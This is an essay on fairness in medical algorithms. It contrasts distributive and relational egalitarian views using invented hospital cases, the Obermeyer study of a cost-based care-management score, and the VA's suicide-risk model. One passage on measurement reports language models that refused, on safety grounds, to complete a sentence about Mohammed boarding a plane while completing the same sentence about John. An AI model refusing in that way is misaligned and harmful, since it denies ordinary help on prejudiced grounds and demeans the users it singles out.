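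Some of the relational argument about courts also applies to medicine. When a model misses a patient in need, she may recover slowly and lose her job if she has no sick pay, while a richer patient with the same illness may only have a difficult month. Even if the model were equally sensitive for both groups, its misses would then do more harm to one of them, and a hospital would have a relational reason to lower its threshold for that group. But a hospital with a fixed number of places has to take a place from one patient to give it to another, whereas a court can release one defendant without jailing someone else. Zhang discusses scarcity in the case of an algorithm that decides which homeless people in Los Angeles County get housing. Zhang argues that even a lottery would be inadequate because everyone needs a home to live as an equal, so the county has to end the shortage. A hospital might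 be able to hire more nurses for home visits, but it can't increase the supply of donor kidneys so easily.

Zhang's test is also close to a distributive one. A sufficientarian who used capabilities to judge whether people have enough would look at much the same facts. The test is relational in its reason for choosing those capabilities, which is that people need them to deal with one another as equals.

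### A hiring game

*It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, by Benjamin Fish and Luke Stark, models a single relationship, between a firm and a job candidate. The firm offers a wage *w* between 0 and 3. If the candidate accepts, she gets *w* − 1 and the firm gets 2 − *w*, so together they gain 1, and a wage of 1.5 splits the gain evenly. If she refuses, both get whatever payoffs are available to them in the rest of the market. A payoff of zero separates acceptable from unacceptable outcomes.

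Suppose the worker and the firm both believe that she could get only 0.5 elsewhere, and the firm doesn't expect to hire anyone for less. It offers 0.5 and she accepts, so her payoff is −0.5 and the firm's is 1.5. Another employer might have paid her 1.5, but she never refuses the offer, so nobody finds out. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium because each side does the best it can given its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. A wage of 1.5 would have been just as stable if both had expected it. Fish and Stark call an outcome "blatantly unfair" if one player gets zero or less when another equilibrium would give both a positive payoff.

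They prove that a firm can satisfy many of the usual fairness criteria while producing a blatantly unfair outcome. The simplest way is to offer everyone 0.5. Every group then gets the same offers, and so do any two equally qualified people. The firm can do this without disliking anyone or thinking anyone unproductive. An auditor cannot find the problem by examining the firm's rule alone, because the same offer is harmless to a candidate who knows she can get 1.5 elsewhere and turns it down.

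The untested beliefs have a counterpart in a hospital, though the wages and payoffs have no obvious one. Suppose the staff of the home-visit programme believe that people in one district won't open the door to a nurse, so they never send one. People in the district expect to be turned down, so they never apply. The records will then contain no visits that could prove either belief wrong, and a model trained on those records may reproduce the staff's belief.

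The definition covers only a small part of equality. Under it, a split that gives the candidate 0.01 and the firm 0.99 is not blatantly unfair. Fish and Stark accept that relational equality is hard to formalise, and they try to define only its most obvious violations.

### The structures behind an algorithm

Other philosophers use Young's idea of structural injustice to examine the conditions in which people build and use algorithms. As Kong explains, Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) that algorithms can expose marginalised groups to further injustice even when no company or employee is clearly to blame.

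Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, apply the idea to health care. They divide the making of a medical algorithm into choosing a problem, assembling data, building and testing the model, and using and monitoring it. Most fairness tests begin after someone has chosen the problem. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects White people, gets 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is about as severe. Developers also need digital records, which are more plentiful in rich countries. A model for cystic fibrosis could therefore have the same error rates for every group even if nobody had built one for sickle cell anaemia. Lin and Chen hold that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure, not only software engineers, shares responsibility for changing it.

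Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, judge the use of an algorithm by whether it adds to racial stratification or reduces it. They point out that insurers commonly try to match each customer's premium to her expected costs. If racism has made Black Americans sicker, an insurer with perfectly accurate predictions will charge them more for health cover. These higher premiums worsen an existing racial hierarchy, so the pricing fails Kassam and Marino's test even though it satisfies parity of accuracy.

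Adding to an injustice is a more serious fault in an algorithm than leaving it in place. Almost any medical tool, even an accurate thermometer, leaves injustices in place, so that alone can't make a tool unfair. The insurer's algorithm can be accused of adding to an injustice.

Tiribelli (2025), in *Toward Healthcare (Social) Justice*, argues that designers should stop treating biases as mere bugs, because gender and ethnic biases in medical AI can be signs of the social conditions that have long shaped people's access to care. Drawing on theories of affirmative action, Tiribelli argues that designers can use these biases to decide where to compensate. Suppose a hospital uses a model to allocate places in a care programme, and the model scores people in one district too low because they rarely see a doctor. Correcting the scores would get them their places. If the hospital also asked why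 they rarely see a doctor, it might learn that the clinic closes before they finish work. But the same bias could come from a mistake in the records, so the hospital would have to investigate before it compensated anyone.

### Questions for a real system

These accounts suggest some questions that a hospital, a regulator or a patients' group could ask about a particular algorithm:

1. Who chose the problem, the target variable and the inputs, and could the patients concerned have changed those choices?
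2. Does the system describe, label or leave out any group in a way that marks its members as inferior or abnormal?
3. Can a patient find out what the system has recorded and inferred about her, and why, and get a mistake put right?
4. Can she turn down extra help, or the label that comes with it, without losing anything else?
5. Do errors do more damage to some groups' health, work or standing than to others'?
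6. If the hospital were wrong about the people it turns away, or about those who never apply, would it find out?
7. Does using the system widen an existing hierarchy between groups?

Group error rates help answer the question about damage, but the hospital also needs to know what happened to patients afterwards. To answer the other questions, it would have to read contracts and letters, and talk to patients and staff.

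### Vagueness, measurement and the burden of asking

Critics can fairly call words such as "inferior" and "adequately justified" vague. A patient who loses her place may think that no justification is adequate. Forst's principle limits this problem somewhat because it is reciprocal. People who demand reasons must also offer them, and "I want the place" gives others no reason to agree. But a patient with the greatest need and a patient who would gain the most can both offer good reasons, and the principle gives no way to choose between them. It is much more useful for identifying failures. An insurer that gives no reason has violated it, however we define "adequate". Distributive theorists also use vague words, such as "need" and "enough", but once a designer has defined them, she can calculate who gets the care, which nobody can do from the seven questions.

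Relational equality can be measured in part, despite the complaint that it can't be. A hospital can check whether patients can see their profiles, and count how many ask for changes and how many succeed. A low number of requests may mean that patients are content or that they have given up. Representational harm is harder to quantify. Kong offers no score for it, and treats the presence of any one of the four forms as enough to establish it. Kong also describes what can go wrong when developers rely on a mechanical fix. Some language models refused, on safety grounds, to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but completed the same sentence about John with a flight to Hawaii. The difference in treatment is insulting even though neither response contains an insult. Researchers are still trying to develop measures, as in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*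 (2026).

The burden on patients is a more serious problem for Giovanola and Tiribelli, who make help depend on an explicit request. Patients then have to know the help exists, have the time and confidence to ask, and trust the hospital with the answer. Suppose the home-visit programme, with 200 people in need in X and 400 in Y, had a place for everyone who asked. If 80% of those in X asked but only 50% in Y, where more people have reason to distrust doctors, the hospital would help 160 people in X and 200 in Y. Half the people in need in Y would go without, even if the algorithm made no errors. A rule meant to show respect would produce a distributive inequality that would be unfair under the two distributive parts of Giovanola and Tiribelli's own account.

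They seem to notice the difficulty, because they later allow the system to offer help when a patient asks or when it has "properly recognised" her need. The second condition covers people who stay silent, but it also brings back the risk of treating a capable 80-year-old as helpless. The hospital could avoid much of the conflict by offering help without waiting to be asked and letting patients decline. If the help is cheap, such as assistance with a form, the hospital can offer it to every applicant without singling anyone out. It can't offer everyone a nurse's visit, so it would have to approach the people the algorithm picks out and tell them why. Some will dislike how they are described, but they can refuse the visit and have the description corrected, which is a lighter burden than having to discover a service that nobody told them about.

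## Where the two approaches give different verdicts

Distributive and relational theorists agree that many of the same algorithms are unfair, because patients who get worse care often have lower social standing too. This makes it hard to tell from real cases whether the worse care or the lower standing makes an algorithm unfair. Hypothetical cases can help by including one without the other.

### Three invented cases

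Two hospitals each have ten places in a care programme and identical lists of thirty applicants. One hospital gives the places to the applicants with the highest clinical scores. The other uses the same scores, but its manager despises a local minority and takes five points off every applicant who belongs to it. Three of the thirty applicants do. Two of them are so ill that they still get places, and the third would not have got one even without the deduction, so both hospitals treat the same ten people.

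Anyone who looks only at results has to say that the hospitals did equally well. A distributive theorist who also cares about chances can object to a standing policy of deducting points, because it makes it more likely that some member of the minority will lose a place. Voorhoeve, for example, thinks unequal prospects can be unfair, which is why two patients who need the same kidney should have equal chances of getting it. To remove this objection, suppose the manager made the deduction just once, after seeing the scores. He knew it would change nothing and did it only because he liked to see those people marked down.

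Relational egalitarians still object. Bengtson (2024) explains in *Unjust equal relations* that people relate as moral equals only if they take one another's interests and autonomy to be equally important at a fundamental level, and the manager doesn't. The objection assumes that an institution can wrong people by how it treats them, whatever they end up with. Cass (2024), in *The distinctiveness of relational equality*, describes a similar case by the philosopher Christian Schemmel, in which one region has barely drinkable water. The pollution may be natural and either prohibitively expensive or fairly cheap to remove, or the state may have dumped waste there because a religious minority lives in the region. The water is equally bad in all three versions, but the dumping seems the most unjust. The manager's deduction separates treatment from outcome more clearly, because the minority loses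 nothing.

A hypothetical hospital has ten treatment places and twenty patients, all aged 50. Ten of them will die now without treatment and will live to 60 with it. The other ten will live to 60 untreated and to 61 treated. With accurate scores, the hospital treats the dying patients and all twenty live to 60. Suppose a software fault lowers the score of every patient whose record was opened on an odd date, which is half of the dying patients and half of the rest. All ten places then go to patients with even dates. Five patients die at 50 and five others live to 61, a net loss of 45 years of life compared with accurate scoring.

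The main distributive views all condemn this. Someone maximising total benefit counts the lost years, a prioritarian points to the five people who had the least life, and a luck egalitarian notes that nobody chose the date. A sufficientarian who thinks 60 years are enough finds five people short of it. (If she set the threshold at 61, she would have to welcome the fault, since otherwise nobody would reach it.)

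Relational egalitarians have much less to object to. People with odd dates are not a social group, and nobody looks down on them or has power over them because of the date. Ignoring their complaints would be a relational wrong, but suppose the hospital finds the fault the next morning, tells the families and repairs the software. Five people still died early through bad luck, and objecting to that requires the premise that such a loss matters regardless of its effect on anyone's standing.

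The distributive complaint depends on some patients needing treatment more than others. If all twenty were dying and would live to 60 with treatment, ten would die whatever the hospital did. The fault would then work much like a lottery, as long as nobody could choose or predict the date.

Finally, suppose a city uses an algorithm to find people in its poorest district who need a nurse, and raises the number of visits there from 200 to 300 a month. It also publishes a list of the households under the heading "deficient in self-care" and paints the same words on the nurses' cars. The residents are ashamed, and some lose job offers, but the extra care improves their lives by more than the label worsens them.

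Distributive theorists would rather drop the label, since shame harms the residents. But if the donor who pays for the extra visits insists on it, they will accept it so that the residents get the care. A relational egalitarian will say that the city wrongs the residents by publicly ranking them below their neighbours. Cass imagines a state that gives two groups equal resources but declares one of them inferior and provides for it out of noblesse oblige, the duty of the high-born to be generous. The two groups are not equals despite their equal shares, just as the residents' larger share of care doesn't make them their neighbours' equals.

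It is less clear that a relational egalitarian should refuse the donor's money. Anderson counts medical care among the things people need to live as equals, and untreated illness can also lower people's standing. But a relational egalitarian can't treat the label as a harm that enough visits would outweigh.

| | Deduction that changes nothing | Odd-date fault | More care with a public label |
|---|---|---|---|
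| Greatest total benefit | The hospitals did equally well | Bad: 45 years lost | Better than no extra care |
| Priority to the worse off | Equally well | Bad: five people die at 50 | Better, especially as poor people gain |
| Enough for everyone | Equally well | Bad, if 60 years are enough | Better, if more people reach the threshold |
| Luck egalitarianism | Equally well | Unfair: nobody chose the date | Better: an unchosen gap narrows |
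| Relational equality | The second hospital wrongs the minority | No complaint about the fault itself | The city wrongs the residents, though it owes them care |
| Premise behind the difference | Treatment matters apart from results | An unchosen loss matters apart from standing | Care can't make up for a lower rank |

### Is standing one more good to distribute?

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks distributive theorists can reach the relational verdicts by counting one more good. Axelsen and Bidadanure (2018), in *Unequally egalitarian?*, quote his example of Mary and John, who have equal amounts of "social standing" if and only if they relate to each other as equals. Mary has more if she relates to John as a superior to an inferior. A luck egalitarian can then object whenever John has less standing through no fault of his own. Lippert-Rasmussen's chapter *(Luck and Relational)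 Egalitarians of the World, Unite!* cautiously defends the general claim that any objectionable unequal relation can be analysed as an unequal distribution of some related social good. *Hikers in flip-flops* similarly argues that luck egalitarians who count relational goods will agree with relational egalitarians about much of what justice requires within a society.

Axelsen and Bidadanure reply that standing exists between Mary and John, so we can't understand it by looking at what each of them has. This reply is weak, because many ordinary goods also depend on relations, including property and education, which distributive theorists have no trouble accounting for. As Cass points out, owning something partly means being able to exclude other people from it, and a master's degree is worth less if most of your competitors have better qualifications.

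Their better reply is that a society of equals is valuable in itself, and that undermining it can be wrong even if this harms no one. The manager's deduction is a good test of this. If standing matters because it makes people's lives go better, the minority has lost nothing, and the distributive theorist must still say that the hospitals did equally well. She can condemn the manager only by accepting that standing matters even when nobody's life goes worse. That is the relational premise, so calling standing a "good" adds little.

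Cass explains more precisely what is special about standing in terms of civic status, the rank that social, political and legal institutions give people as citizens. This rank depends on goods such as basic liberties, income and health care, on the message institutions send by how they distribute them, and on everyone knowing that everyone else has the same rank. Civic status is relative, because nobody can be a superior unless somebody is an inferior. Abolishing the superior rank therefore benefits the people below it, so it is not levelling down. The difference principle could not justify unequal ranks either, because the best rank the lowest can have is an equal one.

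Civic status also doesn't add up over time. Two people who take turns as master and servant for equal periods have the same total power over a lifetime, but they are never equals. By the same reasoning, the city couldn't make up for this year's label by honouring the residents next year. Cass's account is less help with the manager's deduction if the manager keeps it secret, since a message that nobody receives can hardly change anyone's rank. The objection then has to rest on the manager's failure to regard the patients as equals.

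Lippert-Rasmussen could accept most of this and say that standing is a good with its own strict rule that everyone must have the same amount at every moment. So whether standing is "really" a good seems to matter much less than whether people can trade it for other goods, average it over a lifetime, or forfeit it. Even relational egalitarians can disagree about forfeiture. Bengtson cites Lippert-Rasmussen's distinction between an outcome version of their view, on which everyone must relate as equals, and a luck version, on which inferior standing is objectionable only if people are not responsible for it. Someone who held the luck version might not object to a public label for smokers.

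### Two separate complaints

Schemmel also uses an example of Thomas Pogge's, in which a group of people lack a vital nutrient. The law may forbid them to buy it, shops may lawfully refuse to sell it to them, or they may have a treatable genetic defect that society leaves untreated. The shortage is the same in each case, but the injustice seems to differ. Floris (2023), in *Egalitarian Relations, Unequal Distributions, and Functioning Self-Respect*, varies the shortage instead. A state forbids a group to buy food containing vitamin D, the lack of which is assumed to cause migraines. In one version the group has no other source and suffers severely. In others its members can get some of the vitamin, or nearly enough, from nature. The state shows the same contempt in every version, but the injustice seems smaller when the migraines are less severe. Floris concludes that treatment and distribution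 may each matter in their own right.

In *On Egalitarian Pluralism and the Fragility of Self-Respect*, Schemmel (2023) answers that relational egalitarians can explain the difference, because the more people can make others suffer, the more power they have over them. This works for a ban but not for the odd-date fault, because nobody exercises power through the fault. But Schemmel also thinks any inequality in socially produced goods needs a justification, and a hospital can't justify one that its own faulty software produced. His theory would therefore condemn the fault, unlike the narrower relational view in the table, but it would do so through a distributive test. He doubts that inequalities with no social origin and no effect on relations are matters of justice. Berkey objects in *Relational Egalitarianism and the Grounds of Entitlements to Health Care* that relational views give entitlements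 to care an implausible basis, and this objection is strongest for such inequalities.

Voorhoeve accepts both complaints and keeps them separate. He measures unfair bad luck over a person's whole life, whereas a person can lose their standing as an equal citizen at any time. He thinks each view fills a gap in the other. Relational egalitarians want public decisions to give everyone's interests equal weight, but utilitarians claim to do that too, so the relational view needs a theory of fair distribution to specify what equal weight means. Luck egalitarians don't object to inequalities that people have chosen, and relational equality explains why some of these are still bad.

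People guided by the two concerns can rank patients differently. Voorhoeve imagines a shy person with a speech impediment and tendinitis, who loves playing the piano at home. She would rather have the tendinitis cured, and someone who ranks treatments by well-being should agree. A relational egalitarian may put the speech impediment first, because it is a greater barrier to taking part in public life. Strokes late in life are a more common example. Under the Norwegian proposal to give more weight to people with poor lifetime health, an extra healthy year for an elderly stroke patient would count a third as much as one for a patient with multiple sclerosis. But a stroke can take away a person's ability to deliberate and look after herself. Relational egalitarians have a strong reason to protect that ability, and a score based only on lifetime health would leave that reason out.

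Voorhoeve's view handles the invented cases well. On his view, the manager's deduction violates only equal citizenship, and the odd-date fault is unfair bad luck. If the fault had hit an ethnic minority that already had worse prospects, there would be a further complaint about the same five deaths, because they could help make its members second-class citizens. The two concerns conflict in the case of the city's label. Voorhoeve has no formula for weighing them and relies on deliberation and educated judgment, so he can explain why the donor's offer is troubling but does not settle whether the city should take it.

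### Harm without a relational wrong

Some philosophers think we can explain what is wrong with unfair algorithms without relational equality. Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* considers systems that don't use group membership as a variable but still disadvantage a group through other variables that correlate with membership. Thomsen argues that this is bad when and because it causes harm, and that unequal selection rates, accuracy or types of error are not bad in themselves, since removing them may mean levelling down.

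In one of Thomsen's examples, a program diagnoses tumours correctly for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients. If the developers could raise the lower figure without reducing the higher one, their failure to do so harms minority patients. If no better program is possible, the extra mistakes are unfortunate, but the unequal treatment doesn't cause them. The case is harder when the developers can only move mistakes from one group to the other. This always happens when the number of places is fixed, as at a university that admits exactly 100 students. Changing the ranking then changes who loses but not how many people do, so it seems that harm can't explain why it matters who loses. Thomsen calls this objection "Musical chairs".

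Thomsen answers that the same loss does more harm to some people, often because they are poor, so shifting losses to them increases the total harm. Unequal treatment can also cause harm of its own. Suppose a hospital diagnoses majority patients with software and minority patients by tossing a coin. In addition to being harmed by wrong diagnoses, minority patients who find out will feel humiliated, and other people may take the policy as evidence that minority patients matter less. Thomsen counts stigma, distrust and loss of self-esteem as harms, and they can affect members of the minority who were never patients at the hospital.

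This covers much of what worries relational egalitarians. Thomsen can count the city's label as a reason against its programme, though the extra care may outweigh it. The manager's deduction is harder for Thomsen to account for. It will do harm if it becomes known, but not if it stays secret. A secret deduction wouldn't meet Thomsen's definition of discrimination, which requires the treatment to be disadvantageous. Thomsen allows that things other than harm may make discrimination bad, so this is no contradiction. But to replace the relational diagnosis, Thomsen would have to show that harmless contempt is not wrong, or that we object to the manager only because people like him usually do harm. The second suggestion has some merit, because in a real hospital a manager who keeps marking down a minority will eventually deprive somebody of a place.

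Thomsen would also have to say whose options determine whether a mistake is avoidable. The developers may be unable to improve on 95% with the data they have, but somebody decided which patients to collect data from. If the health service could have made a different decision ten years ago, the extra mistakes were avoidable, and we need to judge more than the developers' treatment of patients.

### Who may call an algorithm biased

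*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* challenges the charge of bias itself. To call an algorithm biased in a law, an official guideline or a campaign is to demand that someone repair it, restrict it or compensate people. According to the paper, we may use power or pressure to make such a demand only if no one could reasonably disagree with it, because otherwise we are imposing our will on others. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if it persists between people who reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated to do right, so some vaccine mandates would meet the paper's condition.

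The paper argues that most charges of algorithmic bias would fail because they assume that inequality is bad in itself, which sufficientarians, utilitarians and libertarians can reasonably deny. The charges also assume that adding to a structural injustice is always wrong. Taylor Swift benefits from prejudices about looks and race, and her ticket sales make some unjust inequalities worse, but it is hard to believe that selling tickets is wrong of her.

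The paper's main example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Trained graders detect 90% of the patients who need a specialist. An algorithm detects 97% of them in one ethnic group, M, and 100% in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would forbid its use, and a moderate one would find something wrong with it. A sufficientarian might find nothing wrong, because 97% is plausibly more than anyone is entitled to. Officials therefore shouldn't call the algorithm biased. If it detected only 89% in M, patients in that group would get worse care than they do now. Egalitarians, sufficientarians and libertarians could all object, and a utilitarian would use it only for patients outside M.

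In a further version, members of M attend screening less often, partly because they have insecure jobs and can't take time off. They make up at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of referrals. The 97% algorithm finds more cases among the members who attend, but it helps others more, so M's share of referrals falls to 7.1%. According to the paper, this is still not bias, because one can reasonably deny that a diagnostic tool, or the doctor using it, has to solve problems of employment.

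This is a strong argument against treating every gap as proof of bias, but it has less force against relational complaints. Someone who says that nobody consulted the members of M, or that a letter described them as deficient, is not assuming that everyone should get the same. The paper would have to show that these complaints, too, are open to reasonable disagreement. That could be awkward, because the paper itself relies on a relational idea when it argues that imposing contested demands fails to treat people as moral equals. Its defenders could reply that this is a much thinner kind of equality than Anderson's, one that restricts how we make demands of each other. They would then have to explain why critics must justify their demands to the hospital when the hospital need not justify the algorithm to its patients in the same way.

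The paper defines a biased algorithm as one whose use would wrongly create or worsen unjust inequalities, in a way that no one could reasonably deny. The odd-date fault seems to qualify, since it gives some patients less than the accepted standard of care for no reason. The manager's deduction does not, because it leaves no inequality in anyone's care. The paper accepts disrespect as one possible explanation of why discrimination is wrong, but its definition would include the deduction only if it counted unequal respect as an unjust inequality, much as Lippert-Rasmussen proposes.

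## Need, and the use of predicted cost to measure it

The best-documented real case of unequal treatment by a medical algorithm concerns "high-risk care management", which resembles the home-visit programme. American health systems offer chronically ill patients extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses, and they use commercial algorithms to choose which patients get the offer. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

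Ideally, the places would go to the patients who would benefit most. To find them, a health system would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme, which is difficult. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers try to predict need.

### Equal scores and unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues could study a commercial algorithm closely, which outsiders rarely can, because they had its scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th, her doctor received information about her and a prompt to consider enrolling her.

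The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict, then compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

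The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It used insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The score was roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for health.

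Predicted cost understated Black patients' need because their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if treatment often came late. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes. Even with insurance, poor patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients distrust the health system, which some studies trace to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated.

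### What changes when health replaces cost

To estimate how many Black patients the score kept out, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not have done this, because the simulation used illnesses that nobody knew about when the algorithm produced its scores. The simulation also left sick White patients below the threshold.

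A second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three new models without race, changing only the target variable. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Share of all costs in this group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
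| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those selected. The illness model is worse at finding expensive patients, but the patients it selects account for almost as much avoidable cost as those selected by the total-cost model.

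Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores.

### After the study

The paper did not name the algorithm or its developer, but it was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Eight leading insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports that New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm unless the company could show that it did not discriminate.

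UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", which was its purpose. That is true, but it doesn't help a hospital that uses the score to find patients in need. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum also called the conclusions "misleading", because health systems consider much more than cost when they select patients. An analyst quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* pointed out that the study covered only one medical centre, and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how people used it. At that centre, at least, the doctors' judgment made little difference.

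The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million insured patients, and found the same fault in the scores. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the developer tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The trial used stored data, and the researchers hoped that a later version of the product would include the improvement.

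Obermeyer told the United States Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024) that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that developers often described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risk". Ron Wyden, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, says in the committee's record of that hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), that the federal health department did not really oversee such systems.

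Some risk models do not have this fault. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested two of its own diagnosis-based models on Medicare data and found no sign of racial bias by the same definition. It has also become easier to check a target before building a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method for comparing possible targets and tests it on total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions in a sample of only 1,024 patients.

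### A moral choice in the design

A developer who chooses what a model predicts also chooses which patients the programme is for. A model that predicts total cost gives priority to patients who will be expensive. One that predicts avoidable cost favours patients likely to have an emergency, and one that predicts chronic conditions favours the sickest. Developers can use patient records to test how well a model predicts each of these outcomes, but not to determine which outcome should qualify a patient for the programme.

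Webb's other three points of design also mattered here. The model learned from insurance claims, so its data left out people without insurance. In this setting, hospitals had a reason to look for expensive patients because their contracts with insurers made them bear some of the cost of care. And the inputs included past spending, so earlier neglect could directly lower a patient's score. A model that predicted cost from diagnoses alone would give two patients with the same diagnoses the same score, even if doctors had spent much less on one of them. It would probably predict cost less accurately but might identify need better, which may partly explain Milliman's result. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the care-management case to study this effect of the choice of inputs.

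In *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, Grote and Keeling distinguish three notions of bias. An algorithm is formally biased if it is less accurate for people with some property, even a trivial one such as playing golf. The substantive notion concerns the source of the inaccuracy, such as too few patients of one kind in the data, prejudiced treatment by clinicians, or a badly formulated problem. The normative notion concerns whether the bias is morally wrong.

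Even formal bias depends on what a score is meant to measure. Impact Pro's score predicted cost about equally accurately for Black and white patients, but it was not equally accurate as a measure of illness. Grote and Keeling attribute the bias to problem formulation, here the choice to predict cost, and call it indirect discrimination. Prejudiced treatment may also have contributed, since cost understates Black patients' need partly because of how clinicians have treated them.

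A direct measure of health can also miss what a hospital wants to know. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that decision-makers usually want to predict what would happen under conditions that may not occur, but models learn from what did happen. The people running a care programme, for example, need to know how patients would do without extra help. If a patient stayed out of hospital last year because a specialist saw her every week, her records will make her seem to need little care.

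### Two complaints about the same score

For most distributive theorists, the fault is that care did not follow need. Grote and Keeling, using Broome's account of fairness, hold that a patient who needs a medical resource has a claim to it. Black patients had stronger claims than White patients with the same score, but no better chance of a place. Someone who maximises total benefit will agree that care should follow need if the sickest patients gain most from it. A prioritarian has the further reason that the sickest patients are worse off.

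Avoidable cost looks like a better target than total cost, even for a hospital that mainly wants to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up.

The relational complaint is that past exclusion from care became a reason for less care. If a patient had struggled to get appointments or stayed away because she distrusted doctors, the algorithm was likely to give her a lower score, and the hospital was less likely to offer her help. New York's regulators made a similar complaint when they wrote that relying on historic spending "compounds" existing racial bias and in effect makes discrimination a policy.

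Suppose the patients in one county also cost $1,801 less a year than equally ill patients elsewhere, but only because local hospitals charge lower prices. The algorithm would likewise underestimate their need and they would lose places to healthier people, so their distributive complaint would be just as strong. Their relational complaint would be much weaker, because nobody had kept them from seeing a doctor or given them reason to distrust one.

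It is harder to say who wronged the Black patients, because the algorithm did not use race and predicting cost was standard in the industry. Young's idea of structural injustice fits this case better than an accusation of contempt, since the developer and the hospital could both follow ordinary practice and still make an existing disadvantage worse. But if they kept using the same score after learning of this effect, that would be much harder to excuse.

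### Whether a better target is enough

Changing the target is a large improvement by distributive standards but leaves some unfairness. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has recorded, so it may still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* applies an audit procedure to this case and notes that even equal allocation may lead to unequal enrolment, because enrolling depends on trust, language and whether staff can contact the patient. It recommends checking the target before use and then regularly comparing each group's enrolment with its clinical need.

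Changing the target also partly answers the relational complaint, because the hospital no longer treats low spending as evidence of good health. But patients still have no say in what the new score measures, and the obstacles that kept them from care remain. The hospital could use the gap between patients' illness and their spending to decide where to offer extra help, as Tiribelli proposes for biases in general. UnitedHealth said health systems could use the program to find and address gaps in care.

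Obermeyer wants public health programmes to pay for an algorithm only if its developer discloses what it predicts and the algorithm predicts this accurately for protected groups in independent data. He thinks purchasers can check this without knowing how the model works. This check would have exposed the problem with Impact Pro, and an honest label such as "predicted cost" would have given hospitals and patients something to object to. But a particular patient still would not learn why she was passed over, so this falls short of what Giovanola and Tiribelli demand.

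### Group risk among veterans

The care-management algorithm excluded race but had a poor target. REACH VET, which the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) launched in 2017, directly predicted suicide, the outcome the VA wanted to prevent, but its inputs included race and sex. It flags about 6,700 veterans a month for extra help. The Fuller Project's 2024 investigation, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but not to any group of women. The model also rated White men as higher risk.

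The model left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both linked to suicide among women veterans. The VA asks every veteran about sexual trauma, and about one in three women and one in 50 men report it. An official said sexual trauma was not among the most powerful predictors. Slides by the VA researcher McCarthy show that the VA reduced the model to 61 predictors with a statistical method that drops those adding little to accuracy. Women are fewer than one in ten of the VA's patients, so a fact that identifies the women at greatest risk may add little to overall accuracy, even though it may be the most important fact about a particular woman. The VA refused to release data on whom it had flagged, so the investigation could show which factors were missing from the model but not how many women it failed to flag.

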